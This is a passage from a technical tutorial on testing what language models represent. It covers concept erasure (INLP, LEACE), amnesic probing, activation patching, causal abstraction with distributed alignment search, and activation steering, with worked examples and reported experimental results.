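For the activation $h = (2, -1, 3)$ and the direction $w = (1, 0, 0.5)$, the score $w \cdot h$ is 3.5 and $w \cdot w$ is 1.25, so the tester subtracts $3.5/1.25 = 2.8$ times $w$. This leaves $(-0.8, -1, 1.6)$, which has a score of 0. The activation $(0, 4, 1)$, with a score of 0.5, becomes $(-0.4, 4, 0.8)$, which also has a score of 0, so a probe along $w$ can no longer distinguish the two. But their second components are still −1 and 4, so a new probe could separate them if that component is also related to reliability.

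In iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the tester trains a linear probe, projects its direction out of every activation, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats this until no new probe does better than always guessing the most common label. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method to stop classifiers from relying on attributes such as gender. On vectors for words with a strong gender association, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still predicted gender with 85% accuracy.

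INLP can also remove much more than the property. In the earlier example, activations have the form $(z + t,\ t)$, where $z$ (1 or −1) is the source's reliability and $t$ (−3, 0 or 3) depends on the topic. Projecting out the logistic probe's direction, $(1, -1)$, leaves $(t + z/2,\ t + z/2)$, from which a new probe can still predict reliability with an AUROC of 0.67. A second round leaves $(0, 0)$, removing both the remaining information about reliability and the topic.

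It is better to compare the average activation for each label. *LEACE* (2023) proves that these averages are all the same if and only if no linear probe can get a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activation. The proof requires only that the loss be convex, which covers all the usual losses. Its main idea is that replacing each activation with the average for its label never increases a linear probe's expected loss. If the averages are all the same, the probe then receives the same input every time, so it can do no better than one that ignores the activation.

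Many transformations make the averages equal. Least-squares concept erasure, the method that gives the paper its name, is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared change. For a property with two values, let $\delta$ be the mean-difference direction, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how the components vary together. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, the formula becomes

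$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}\, \delta .$$

The fraction estimates the property after allowing for other sources of variation, such as topic. The formula subtracts that estimate times $\delta$. In the example, $\delta$ is $(2, 0)$, the fraction equals $z/2$, and the result is $(t, t)$.

| Erasure | What remains of $(z + t,\ t)$ | Average squared change | Can a linear probe still predict reliability? |
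| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INLP, one round | $(t + z/2,\ t + z/2)$ | 0.5 | Yes |
| INLP, two rounds | $(0,\ 0)$ | 13 | No |
| Projecting out $\delta$ | $(0,\ t)$ | 7 | No |
| LEACE | $(t,\ t)$ | 1 | No |

Projecting out the mean-difference direction also equalizes the averages, but it changes the activations more than necessary. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that this kind of projection is the same as LEACE when the components have mean zero, equal variance and no correlation. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection of this kind hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the similarities between other words less.

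*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose a probe gives three reliable sources scores of 1, 1 and −2, and gives every unreliable source a score of 0. Both groups average 0, but the reliable source scores higher in two-thirds of the pairs of one reliable and one unreliable source, so the AUROC is about 0.67. A tester who checks an erasure by AUROC alone may therefore wrongly conclude that it failed.

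### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test whether BERT relies on grammatical properties to predict words. They erased one property at a time from BERT's final activations, passed the altered activations to the word-prediction step, and measured the drop in accuracy.

The control removes the same number of random directions. If this harms performance as much as removing the property's directions does, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the property. In the results below, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, which is why its accuracy started at 94%.

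| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine categories | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse categories | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
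| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A linear probe could tell whether a word started a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer, yet erasing this information from the final layer did not reduce the model's accuracy at predicting words. Across the six properties tested, the probe's accuracy did not predict how much harm erasure at that layer did. In another experiment, erasing phrase starts from layers 5 and 7 did some harm.

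The evidence on grammatical relations is weak because INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, both kinds of removal reduced accuracy to 4.7%.

When Elazar and colleagues hid the target word and erased the coarse part-of-speech categories from BERT, accuracy on determiners, such as "the" and "a", fell from 82% to 17%, and accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In some cases, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". One would expect these mistakes from a model that lacks information about which kind of word belongs in a gap, so they meet Harding's requirement that the output get worse in an expected way.

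Another control added the erased property back as an extra input and retrained the word-prediction step. If accuracy recovers, losing the property can explain the earlier drop. When the target word was visible, accuracy recovered fully for coarse parts of speech and almost fully for fine ones (93%, against 94% originally). For grammatical relations it reached only 74%, so in that case INLP had probably also removed other useful information.

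The choice of erasure method can change the conclusion. *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment, erasing part of speech from one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions without completely hiding part of speech from a linear classifier, while LEACE hid it by removing 17. The damage peaked at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. The LEACE result is more credible, because removing 360 dimensions can harm the model in many ways besides hiding part of speech.

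### What erasure misses and what it damages

Later layers can recover a property that was erased from an earlier one. Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer at a time and trained new probes on the later layers. When the erased layer was among the first seven and the target word was visible, the new probes were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than on an unmodified model.

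In the Harwick passages, for example, neither the verb nor the number is correlated with reliability on its own, so LEACE can remove reliability from layer 16 and leave the verb and number intact. The feed-forward network in layer 17 can then recompute reliability from them, and the output would barely change even if the model uses reliability heavily.

*LEACE* addresses this with concept scrubbing, which erases the property from every layer. The tester fits an eraser at layer 1, applies it, runs the altered activations through to layer 2, fits the next eraser there, and so on. In LLaMA-7B, scrubbing part of speech raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions from every layer left it at 0.69. An older eraser that does not adjust for correlations between components raised the loss to 3.24, so a researcher who used only that method would have overestimated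 how much the model depends on part of speech.

Even LEACE seems to cause some unrelated damage when applied this widely. In Pythia-6.9B, another language model, it raised the loss from 0.64 to 3.57 bits per byte, which is worse than the 2.66 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. A model without information about parts of speech should still be able to use those frequencies, so the scrubbing probably damaged something else.

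Erasure also affects anything correlated with the property. If unreliable outlets in the sample use more exclamation marks, equalizing the two groups' averages will remove some of the information about exclamation marks. A drop in performance could then come from either loss. The best protection is to fit the eraser on balanced texts like the Harwick passages. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also describes a variant of LEACE called SPLINCE, which preserves the covariance between the activations and one other label the tester chooses, such as topic.

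An eraser can also remove too little, leaving information that a classifier can still detect within subgroups. Ravfogel and colleagues note that a classifier may be unable to predict gender across a whole data set but still able to predict it among nurses. Similarly, an eraser fitted on news about all topics might leave a model's information about the reliability of medical sources intact.

### Measuring completeness and selectivity

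An intervention should change the target property thoroughly and leave other properties alone. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) call these aims completeness and selectivity. They measure both with validation probes, which they train on separate data from the probes that guide the intervention. The two aims closely match Harding's ablate and control conditions.

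For an erasure, the ideal is a validation probe that gives every label the same probability. With two labels, completeness is

$$1 - 2\,\delta(\hat{p}, u),$$

where $u$ is the 50/50 distribution and $\delta$ is the total variation distance, which for two labels is the difference in the probability of either one. If the probe still gives 80% to "singular", the distance is 0.3 and completeness is 0.4. Other interventions set a property to its opposite value instead of erasing it. Completeness is then the probability that the probe gives to the new value. Selectivity is 1 if the prediction for another property doesn't change, and 0 if it changes as much as possible.

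Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". Each method was meant to alter the model's information about the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), which determines the verb form, without altering its information about the number of the nearby noun ("keys"). Each method can be applied more or less strongly, and the scores below are for the strength that gave the highest overall score in the final layer. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other two scores, so it is low if either is low.

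| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INLP | Erases, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Sets opposite value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Sets opposite value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Sets opposite value, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Sets opposite value, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

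AlterRep uses the same linear probes as INLP, but pushes each activation to the other side of the probes' boundaries. The three nonlinear methods adjust the activation in small steps until a nonlinear probe predicts the opposite value, an approach from *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023). They did better than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9 but worse in the last three. No method was reliable in every layer. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes the underlying trade-off: a more powerful intervention can be more complete but may also do more collateral damage.

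Setting the opposite value is also a more informative test than removing the information. Before the intervention, BERT chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time. At most intervention strengths, AlterRep reduced this almost to zero, so BERT consistently chose the form that would suit the opposite subject. General damage can't easily explain that, since a model that had only lost the information would still be right about half the time.

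The low completeness of the erasers is harder to interpret. Canby and colleagues note that every sentence has either a singular or a plural subject, so an erased activation may not resemble any that the validation probes were trained on. The 50/50 target also lowers the score, because about 70% of subjects in the data were singular, and a probe that predicted this proportion after a perfect erasure would get a completeness of only 0.6. Canby and colleagues also tested only one small model on one task, and they did not include LEACE. Their results are a good reason to measure both quantities in each new experiment, but they don't establish that erasure always performs this badly.

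### Patching

Patching, also called an interchange intervention, takes the opposite value from a real input instead of constructing it with a probe. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher stores an activation from this run, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and puts the stored activation in the same place. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that place matters for recalling where a landmark is.

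A more specific test uses the four versions of the Harwick passage. While the model processes the version in which auditors upheld 46 of the Ledger's 50 stories, the tester replaces one activation with the corresponding activation from another version. The table shows what should happen to the weight the model gives the Ledger's report.

| Version that supplies the activation | Prediction if the activation carries reliability | Prediction if it carries only the verb |
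| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected 46 (unreliable) | Falls | Falls |
| Rejected 4 (reliable) | No change | Falls |
| Upheld 4 (unreliable) | Falls | No change |

The first row alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. In the second row, if the activation carries only the verb, exchanging it would combine "rejected" with the original 46 and make the Ledger look unreliable. If the activation carries reliability itself, exchanging it would make no difference, because the Ledger is reliable in both versions.

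Even a perfect result on all three rows can be trivial. At the last layer and last token, the activation determines the next token, so replacing it transfers the model's whole answer, however the model arrived at it. Researchers can make the test more specific by patching only one direction. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v ,$$

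which gives input B the score of input A along $v$ and leaves everything orthogonal to $v$ unchanged.

### Matching the model to an algorithm

The predictions in the table come from a small algorithm: read the verb, read the number, work out from the two whether the source is reliable, and weight its claim accordingly. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a network implements such an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues state it with a function $\tau$, which translates the network's state into values for the algorithm's variables, and a function $\omega$, which translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. For every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

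$$\tau\bigl(\text{Run}(\text{network after } i)\bigr) = \text{Run}\bigl(\text{algorithm after } \omega(i)\bigr) .$$

So changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and then making it in the algorithm. In practice, researchers make many interchange interventions and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the percentage of interventions where the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

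A variable in the algorithm can correspond to several components of the network together. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network in which two units jointly encode whether two inputs match. One computes $x_1 - x_2$, the other computes $x_2 - x_1$, and both replace negative results with zero. The units hold 0 and 2 for inputs 3 and 5, and 2 and 0 for inputs 5 and 3. For any matching pair, both hold 0. Swapping in both zeros makes the network classify either mismatched pair as a match. Swapping only one unit would work for one of the pairs but not the other.

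In a language model, a variable is more likely to lie along directions that involve many components. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns these directions. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes DAS as learning a change of basis, which re-expresses each activation in rotated coordinates. The researcher chooses a layer and how many coordinates to swap. For many pairs of inputs, DAS swaps these coordinates, compares the model's output with the output the algorithm predicts, and adjusts the rotation, but not the model's weights, to reduce the difference.

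As with a probe, the researcher must test the learned directions on new inputs. Makelov and colleagues found that DAS could overfit when they trained it on sentences containing only a few names. DAS is trained to find a direction that produces the desired output when swapped, whereas a probe is trained to find one that predicts the property. DAS is therefore good at finding ways to control the model, including ones the model doesn't normally use.

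### Directions that work through inactive pathways

Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this problem with a tiny network. It turns an input $x$ into the activation $(x, 0, x)$ and then computes its output as 0 times the first component, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output is always $x$, and it comes entirely from the third component.

Patching the third component from the input 5 into the input 1 changes $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(1, 0, 5)$, and the output becomes 5, as it should. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two components instead gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The first component varies with the input but can't affect the output, while the second can affect the output but is always zero on real inputs. Patching along their sum uses the variation in the first to make the second nonzero, which creates an activation the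 network would never produce by itself.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". They patched in activations from a version with the first two names in the opposite order, aiming to make the model answer "John". They then measured the percentage of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" that the patch removed. At 100%, the preference is gone on average, and above 100% it is reversed.

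| What they patched | In the feed-forward network of layer 8 | In the residual stream after layer 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The direction DAS found | 47% | 141% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 14% |

In the feed-forward network, the disconnected part of the direction is the part that the network's output weights map to zero. Removing it eliminates most of the patch's effect, although it has no effect by itself. Replacing the whole activation slightly strengthens the preference for "Mary". In the residual stream, the disconnected part is the part that the attention heads mainly responsible for copying the name can't read, and removing it makes little difference.

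Wu and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". The patch in the feed-forward network made GPT-2 choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. In other work they routinely get much higher figures, such as 85%. Makelov and colleagues reply in effect that one component rarely determines an answer alone, and that three components with this much influence would together change the answer.

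Wu and colleagues also show that the test for an illusion can reject a good direction. In the tiny network, both sides agree that the third component carries the signal. But part of that direction is disconnected too, because a combination of the second and third components cancels in the output. Without this part, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly classify the direction as illusory.

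This objection shows that the test fails as a general definition, but it doesn't account for the result in GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues consider whether the feed-forward network contains two representations of name order whose effects normally cancel. They find this implausible because the same would have to be true of many other layers. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing that feed-forward network's weights with random numbers, which contain nothing learned about names.

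For source reliability, the safest place to patch is the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers contributed at the patched token passes through it. If a tester patches a direction inside one component instead, replacing the component's whole activation is a useful check. If patching the direction changes the output but replacing the whole activation doesn't, the direction is probably acting through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

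### Why the mapping has to be simple

DAS uses a rotation, which is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible mapping from activations to variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves the theorem Geiger and colleagues discuss, which states that if the mapping is unrestricted, almost any network matches any algorithm that gives the same outputs. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations, and that for each possible output, some activation produces it. A sufficiently flexible mapping can then work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from its activation, assigns whatever values the algorithm needs, and sends each swap to an activation that produces the required output.

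This happened in their experiments. On the task with Mary and John, nonlinear mappings reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. They also succeeded on the smallest Pythia model, which can't do the task. A perfect score with such a mapping is therefore no evidence that a model has learned the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues call the result a dilemma because some information in these models seems to be nonlinear, so using only linear mappings could miss it. They know of no principled way to balance a mapping's complexity against its accuracy, but one of their findings suggests a partial solution. As the Pythia models trained, simpler mappings became enough to get a perfect score. A tester could therefore report accuracy at several levels of complexity for both the trained model and a copy with random weights, and count only the difference as evidence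 of what the model learned in training. The comparison is worth making for linear mappings too, given the direction that Makelov and colleagues found in a feed-forward network with random weights.

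## Steering the model to test influence on generated text

In steering, the tester adds a fixed direction to the model's activations while it generates text, chooses the strength, and reads the output. Unlike patching, steering isn't limited to activation values that some other input produces. If a direction represents source reliability, adding it should make the model give more weight to the Harwick Ledger's report, and subtracting it should make the model give less. Miao and Ungar's intervention on stated confidence was a test of this kind.

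### The procedure

The tester first estimates a direction $w$ and scales it to length 1. The usual choice is the mean-difference direction, and researchers call steering with it contrastive activation addition. The tester then picks a layer and a set of tokens, often everything from the last token of the prompt onwards, and replaces each activation $h$ there with

$$h' = h + a\,\|h\|\,w ,$$

where $\|h\|$ is the activation's length and $a$ is the strength. If the activation has length 10, a strength of 0.1 adds a vector of length 1. Scaling by length helps because models differ enormously. At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker used, activations had a length of about 10 in a LLaMA model, 40 in a Qwen model and 40,000 in a Gemma model. Scaling doesn't make the models fully comparable, though. They had to use a strength ten times smaller for Gemma, because 0.1 disturbed it far too much.

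The next step is to repeat the run at several strengths, including negative ones. If the claim is right, the effect should grow with the strength over some range and reverse when the sign does. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steer at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 times the mean difference and fit a straight line to the results. They use the slope as their measure of steerability, and a negative slope means that steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

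Any push also changes things that have nothing to do with the property, so two directions are comparable only if they disturb the model equally. Sadeghi and Becker measure this side effect on a set $N$ of 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid x)\bigr) .$$

$p_0$ is the model's next-token distribution after the sentence without the push, and $p_T$ is the distribution with it. The researchers fix $K$ at a small value, between 0.001 and 0.003 nats depending on the model and property, and measure every direction's effect at that value. For small pushes, $K$ grows with the square of the push's strength. So if the side effect $K$ is 0.002 nats for the tester's direction and 0.0005 for a random direction at the same strength, doubling the strength of the random push makes the two about equal.

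A model can be very sensitive to one direction and barely affected by another, so directions of the same length can disturb it by different amounts. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore matches the directions by their side effects. It sets each direction's strength using only neutral text, so that nobody can tune the strength to improve the result. Even with this budget, two pushes that disturb Wikipedia sentences equally may not disturb the task equally. The tester should therefore also check specific abilities, as in the forecaster example, which included a question about how many of the ten events had happened.

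### Measuring the change in the text

For a property such as sentiment, the tester can compare the probabilities of two lists of words, $P$ and $Q$, as the next token:

$$\log \sum_{v \in P} p(v) - \log \sum_{v \in Q} p(v) .$$

Sadeghi and Becker give the model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was". $P$ contains eight positive words, such as "great", and $Q$ eight negative ones. If the positive words have a total probability of 0.3 and the negative ones 0.1, the log-odds are 1.10. If steering changes the totals to 0.4 and 0.05, the log-odds rise to 2.08. This measure detects changes too small to affect which word the model chooses, so steering may change the log-odds without changing the text. For truthfulness, they use a similar measure, the log probability of the true answer minus that of the most probable false one.

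When the model's answer is a number, the tester can parse it from the text or average the possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) uses the weighted average when it asks models to rate states such as how happy they are from 0 to 9. A model that gives 60% to "5" and 40% to "6" gets a rating of 5.4. With either method, the tester should report how often the model fails to give a number. When Martorell and Bianchi steered the smallest Gemma model on how focused it was, only 48% of its answers began with a digit.

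Abstention is easier to count. Sadeghi and Becker search each answer for phrases such as "I don't know" or "not sure".

Some properties of a text, such as how happy it sounds, have no simple marker, so the tester can use a judge. Martorell and Bianchi tested eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each model, they had probes for how happy, interested, focused and impulsive its responses were. For each of 20 user messages per model, they generated one response while pushing towards a property and another while pushing away from it. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the message and the two unlabelled responses in random order, then picked the one that sounded, for example, happier. It picked the intended response 63% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and property, with a median of 82%. Its accuracy rose with the strength of the push for 30 of the 32 combinations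 of model and property.

This is good evidence that the directions change the text in roughly the intended way. But the control pairs were unsteered responses, so the experiment doesn't show how well a judge could tell apart responses steered in opposite ways along a random direction. The judge also needs checking. Luo and colleagues had three people rate 1,368 responses and compared their ratings with an automatic judge's. Agreement was 0.56 on a measure where 1 is perfect, well below the 0.80 they had required in advance, so they relied on the human ratings.

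The measured effect of steering can depend on the measure used. Steering a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters towards happiness at a medium strength let the judge identify the happier response 19 times out of 20. The same steering in longer conversations changed the model's own happiness rating by only 0.04 points. A causal claim about "what the model says" is therefore too vague, and the tester has to choose the measure before seeing the results.

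### Comparing with random directions

As a control, Martorell and Bianchi compared how the ratings of the two smallest LLaMA models changed when steered along each of the four properties' probe directions and along 20 random directions of the same length. Steering along the probe's direction moved the rating more than all 20 random directions did in four of the eight comparisons. In the smallest model, one random direction shifted the focus rating by 3.96 points on the ten-point scale, while the focus probe's direction shifted it by 0.03 points the wrong way. The directions differed in their side effects despite having equal lengths, so some of the random ones may have been much stronger interventions.

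Luo and colleagues matched the side effects. They steered Qwen3-14B along a mean-difference direction meant to make it less likely to agree with a user's false statements, and measured how far its preference between two answers moved. The mean difference moved it by 4.23. They compared this with three sets of 320 directions:

| Comparison directions | 95% of effects were below | Directions with a larger effect than the mean difference |
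| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random, within the eight dimensions where activations vary most | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Mean difference recomputed after randomly swapping labels within pairs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The average effect of the random directions was 1.12, about a quarter of the mean difference's effect. If reversing a direction simply reversed its effect, this average would be close to zero, because a random direction is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. It seems that disturbing this model tends to raise the score whatever the direction. The sign test rules this out as the whole explanation for the mean difference's effect, because reversing that direction lowered the score by 3.90.

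Swapping labels is a harder test than Luo and colleagues intended, because the differences within individual pairs tend to point in a similar direction. Random swaps leave a surplus one way or the other, and rescaling the result to full strength turns even a small surplus into a direction close to the original. A quarter of the recomputed directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the mean difference, and all four that outperformed it were above 0.8. The mean difference failed this comparison by the rule fixed in advance, but that is little evidence about whether unrelated directions would work as well.

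Of the 960 comparison directions, those with a similarity of about 0.3 to the mean difference had 73% of its effect on average. A larger effect than random directions therefore shows that the direction matters, but many quite different directions may have nearly the same effect.

A random-direction control also can't reveal that the tester has mislabeled the direction. Luo and colleagues tested for mislabeling with 64 facts, each in two prompts, one where the user endorsed a wrong answer and one where the user endorsed the right answer. They scored two models in two ways each. When the user was wrong, steering raised the correct answer's score in all four cases, but when the user was right, it lowered that score in three of the four. Steering seems to have made the model contradict the user, which looks like honesty when the user is wrong.

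A test of source reliability also needs a pair of opposite cases, like Blake's and Drew's records in the forecaster example. In one passage, the Ledger can report that the bridge will close in May, and in another, that it will stay open. Steering the model towards reliability should raise the probability it gives to closure in the first passage and lower it in the second.

### Why the best probe need not steer best

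The direction that predicts a property most accurately can be a poor choice for changing that property through steering.

Suppose activations have two components. Texts with and without the property differ by 1 on average in the first component and not at all in the second, so the mean difference is $(1, 0)$. Within each group, both components have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, which means they tend to rise and fall together. The second component then tells the probe how much of the first is shared noise, and the best linear probe subtracts it. This probe, called the Fisher discriminant, is

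$$\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix} .$$

If the groups follow normal distributions, the AUROC depends only on $d'$, the gap between the average scores divided by the standard deviation within each group:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\bigl(d' / \sqrt{2}\bigr) ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The gap is 1 for both directions. The variance of the score is 1 along the mean difference, but only $1 + 0.64 - 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.36$ along the discriminant. So $d'$ is 1 for the mean difference and $1/0.6 = 1.67$ for the discriminant, and their AUROCs are 0.76 and 0.88.

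Steering with a vector of length 1 along the mean difference adds 1 to the first component and nothing to the second. A vector of the same length along the discriminant adds 0.78 to the first and subtracts 0.62 from the second, although texts with and without the property don't differ in the second component. Subtracting the second component helps a probe estimate the property because it removes noise, but changing that noise by steering doesn't change the property.

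Which direction steers better depends on how the later layers use the activation. If they use only the first component, the mean difference has the larger effect. If they subtract the second component as the probe does, the discriminant has the larger effect, but it also changes a component that the model may need for something else. An experiment is therefore needed to determine which direction works better in a given model.

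### From the best probe to the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker ran this experiment in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They computed a series of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\delta ,$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the two groups and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for the covariance, as the discriminant does, and a very large one gives the mean difference. In the two-component example, $\lambda = 1$ gives $(1, -0.4)$ with an AUROC of 0.84, and $\lambda = 10$ gives $(1, -0.07)$ with 0.77. Sadeghi and Becker express $\lambda$ in multiples of $\tau$, the average variance per component, which is 1 in the example.

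The experiments covered 13 values of $\lambda$ and the mean difference, at a layer a little before the middle of each model. The truthfulness data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and the sentiment data were 2,000 restaurant and business reviews from Yelp. Each direction's AUROC and steering effect were measured on texts not used to compute that direction.

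Probing worked best near $\lambda = \tau$, where AUROCs were 0.96 to 0.98; at the mean difference, they fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering worked best much nearer the mean difference, with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. The best $\lambda$ was larger for steering than for probing for both properties in all three models.

The table shows the steering effect at $\lambda = \tau$ as a percentage of the mean difference's effect. In the main experiment, the texts for the probe differed from the prompts for steering. The last column comes from a control that used the same format for both.

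| Property | Model | Best AUROC | Steering effect at $\lambda = \tau$ | Steering effect with matched texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.96 | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.96 | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.97 | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.98 | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.97 | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.98 | 100% | 54% |

In the main experiment on truthfulness, steering along the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along the mean difference. A tester who steered LLaMA along a probe with an AUROC of 0.96 would see about a fifth of the effect that the mean difference produces, and might conclude that truthfulness hardly influences the model's answers. In Gemma, a tester could wrongly dismiss the mean difference because it barely separates true from false answers, with an AUROC of 0.60, even though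 steering along it changed the model's preference for true answers almost as much as in Qwen.

Sentiment looked like an exception when the probe and the steering prompt used different texts. The best sentiment probe, at $3\tau$ in LLaMA and Qwen and at $\tau$ in Gemma, steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better. However, the probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the phrase about the overall experience. With matched texts, the gain from an intermediate direction disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The 130% for Gemma arose instead because removing an instruction from the truthfulness prompt cut the mean difference's own effect by about two-thirds. Even in that case, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best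 probes were.

A simple model, in which the output responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference, explains most of these results. The directions at the probe end had a cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, but the side-effect budget allowed Sadeghi and Becker to push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along them. The simple model therefore predicts that these directions have 33% to 63% of the mean difference's effect at $\lambda = \tau$. Its individual predictions are often inaccurate, but it correctly predicts where steering works best in all six cases.

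Sadeghi and Becker also repeated the measurements at ten depths in each model. The best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and property. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where steering with the mean difference had no effect. A probe can also work well at a layer where steering has almost no effect. In LLaMA, the AUROC for truthfulness stayed between 0.94 and 0.96 from layer 10 to layer 28, while the steering effect of the mean difference fell from 0.46 nats to 0.01.

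These results cover directions computed with a formula, not trained logistic probes, and the truthfulness measure is a change in the model's preference, not its accuracy. Within those limits, they strongly support choosing the probing direction and the steering direction separately.

#### Moving directions between models

Sadeghi and Becker next asked whether a direction from one model works in another. They fitted a linear map $M$ from model A's activations to model B's, using only neutral text, and a separate map back. A steering direction is a change in A's activation, so they apply the forward map to it. A probe is a weighted sum, so to use A's probe in B they need to express A's activation in terms of B's. This means multiplying the probe's weights by the transpose of the map back:

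$$\delta_B = M_{A \to B}\,\delta_A , \qquad w_B = M_{B \to A}^\top\, w_A .$$

In 12 transfers between pairs of models, the transferred probes had 81% to 91% of the advantage over chance that the target model's own probe had. The mean differences kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of the 12 transfers. This suggests that models are more alike in where a property can be read than in how it can be changed.

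The evidence for that is modest. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a probe can lose a third of its $d'$ and still keep 85% of its advantage over chance. Measured by $d'$, probes did better than steering in only nine transfers. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts much less well than neutral text, which could explain some of the lost steering effect. Nine of the 12 transfers were inconclusive under the categories Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance.

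### Steering towards "I don't know"

Sadeghi and Becker's most practical experiment concerns questions a model can't answer. They used 4,000 questions from PopQA, such as who directed a particular film, and told the models they could reply "I don't know". Each model answered each question once with greedy decoding and five times with random sampling. Among the questions where all six answers failed, they counted a wrong greedy answer as a confident error if at least four of the samples repeated it, and as an uncertain error if at most two did.

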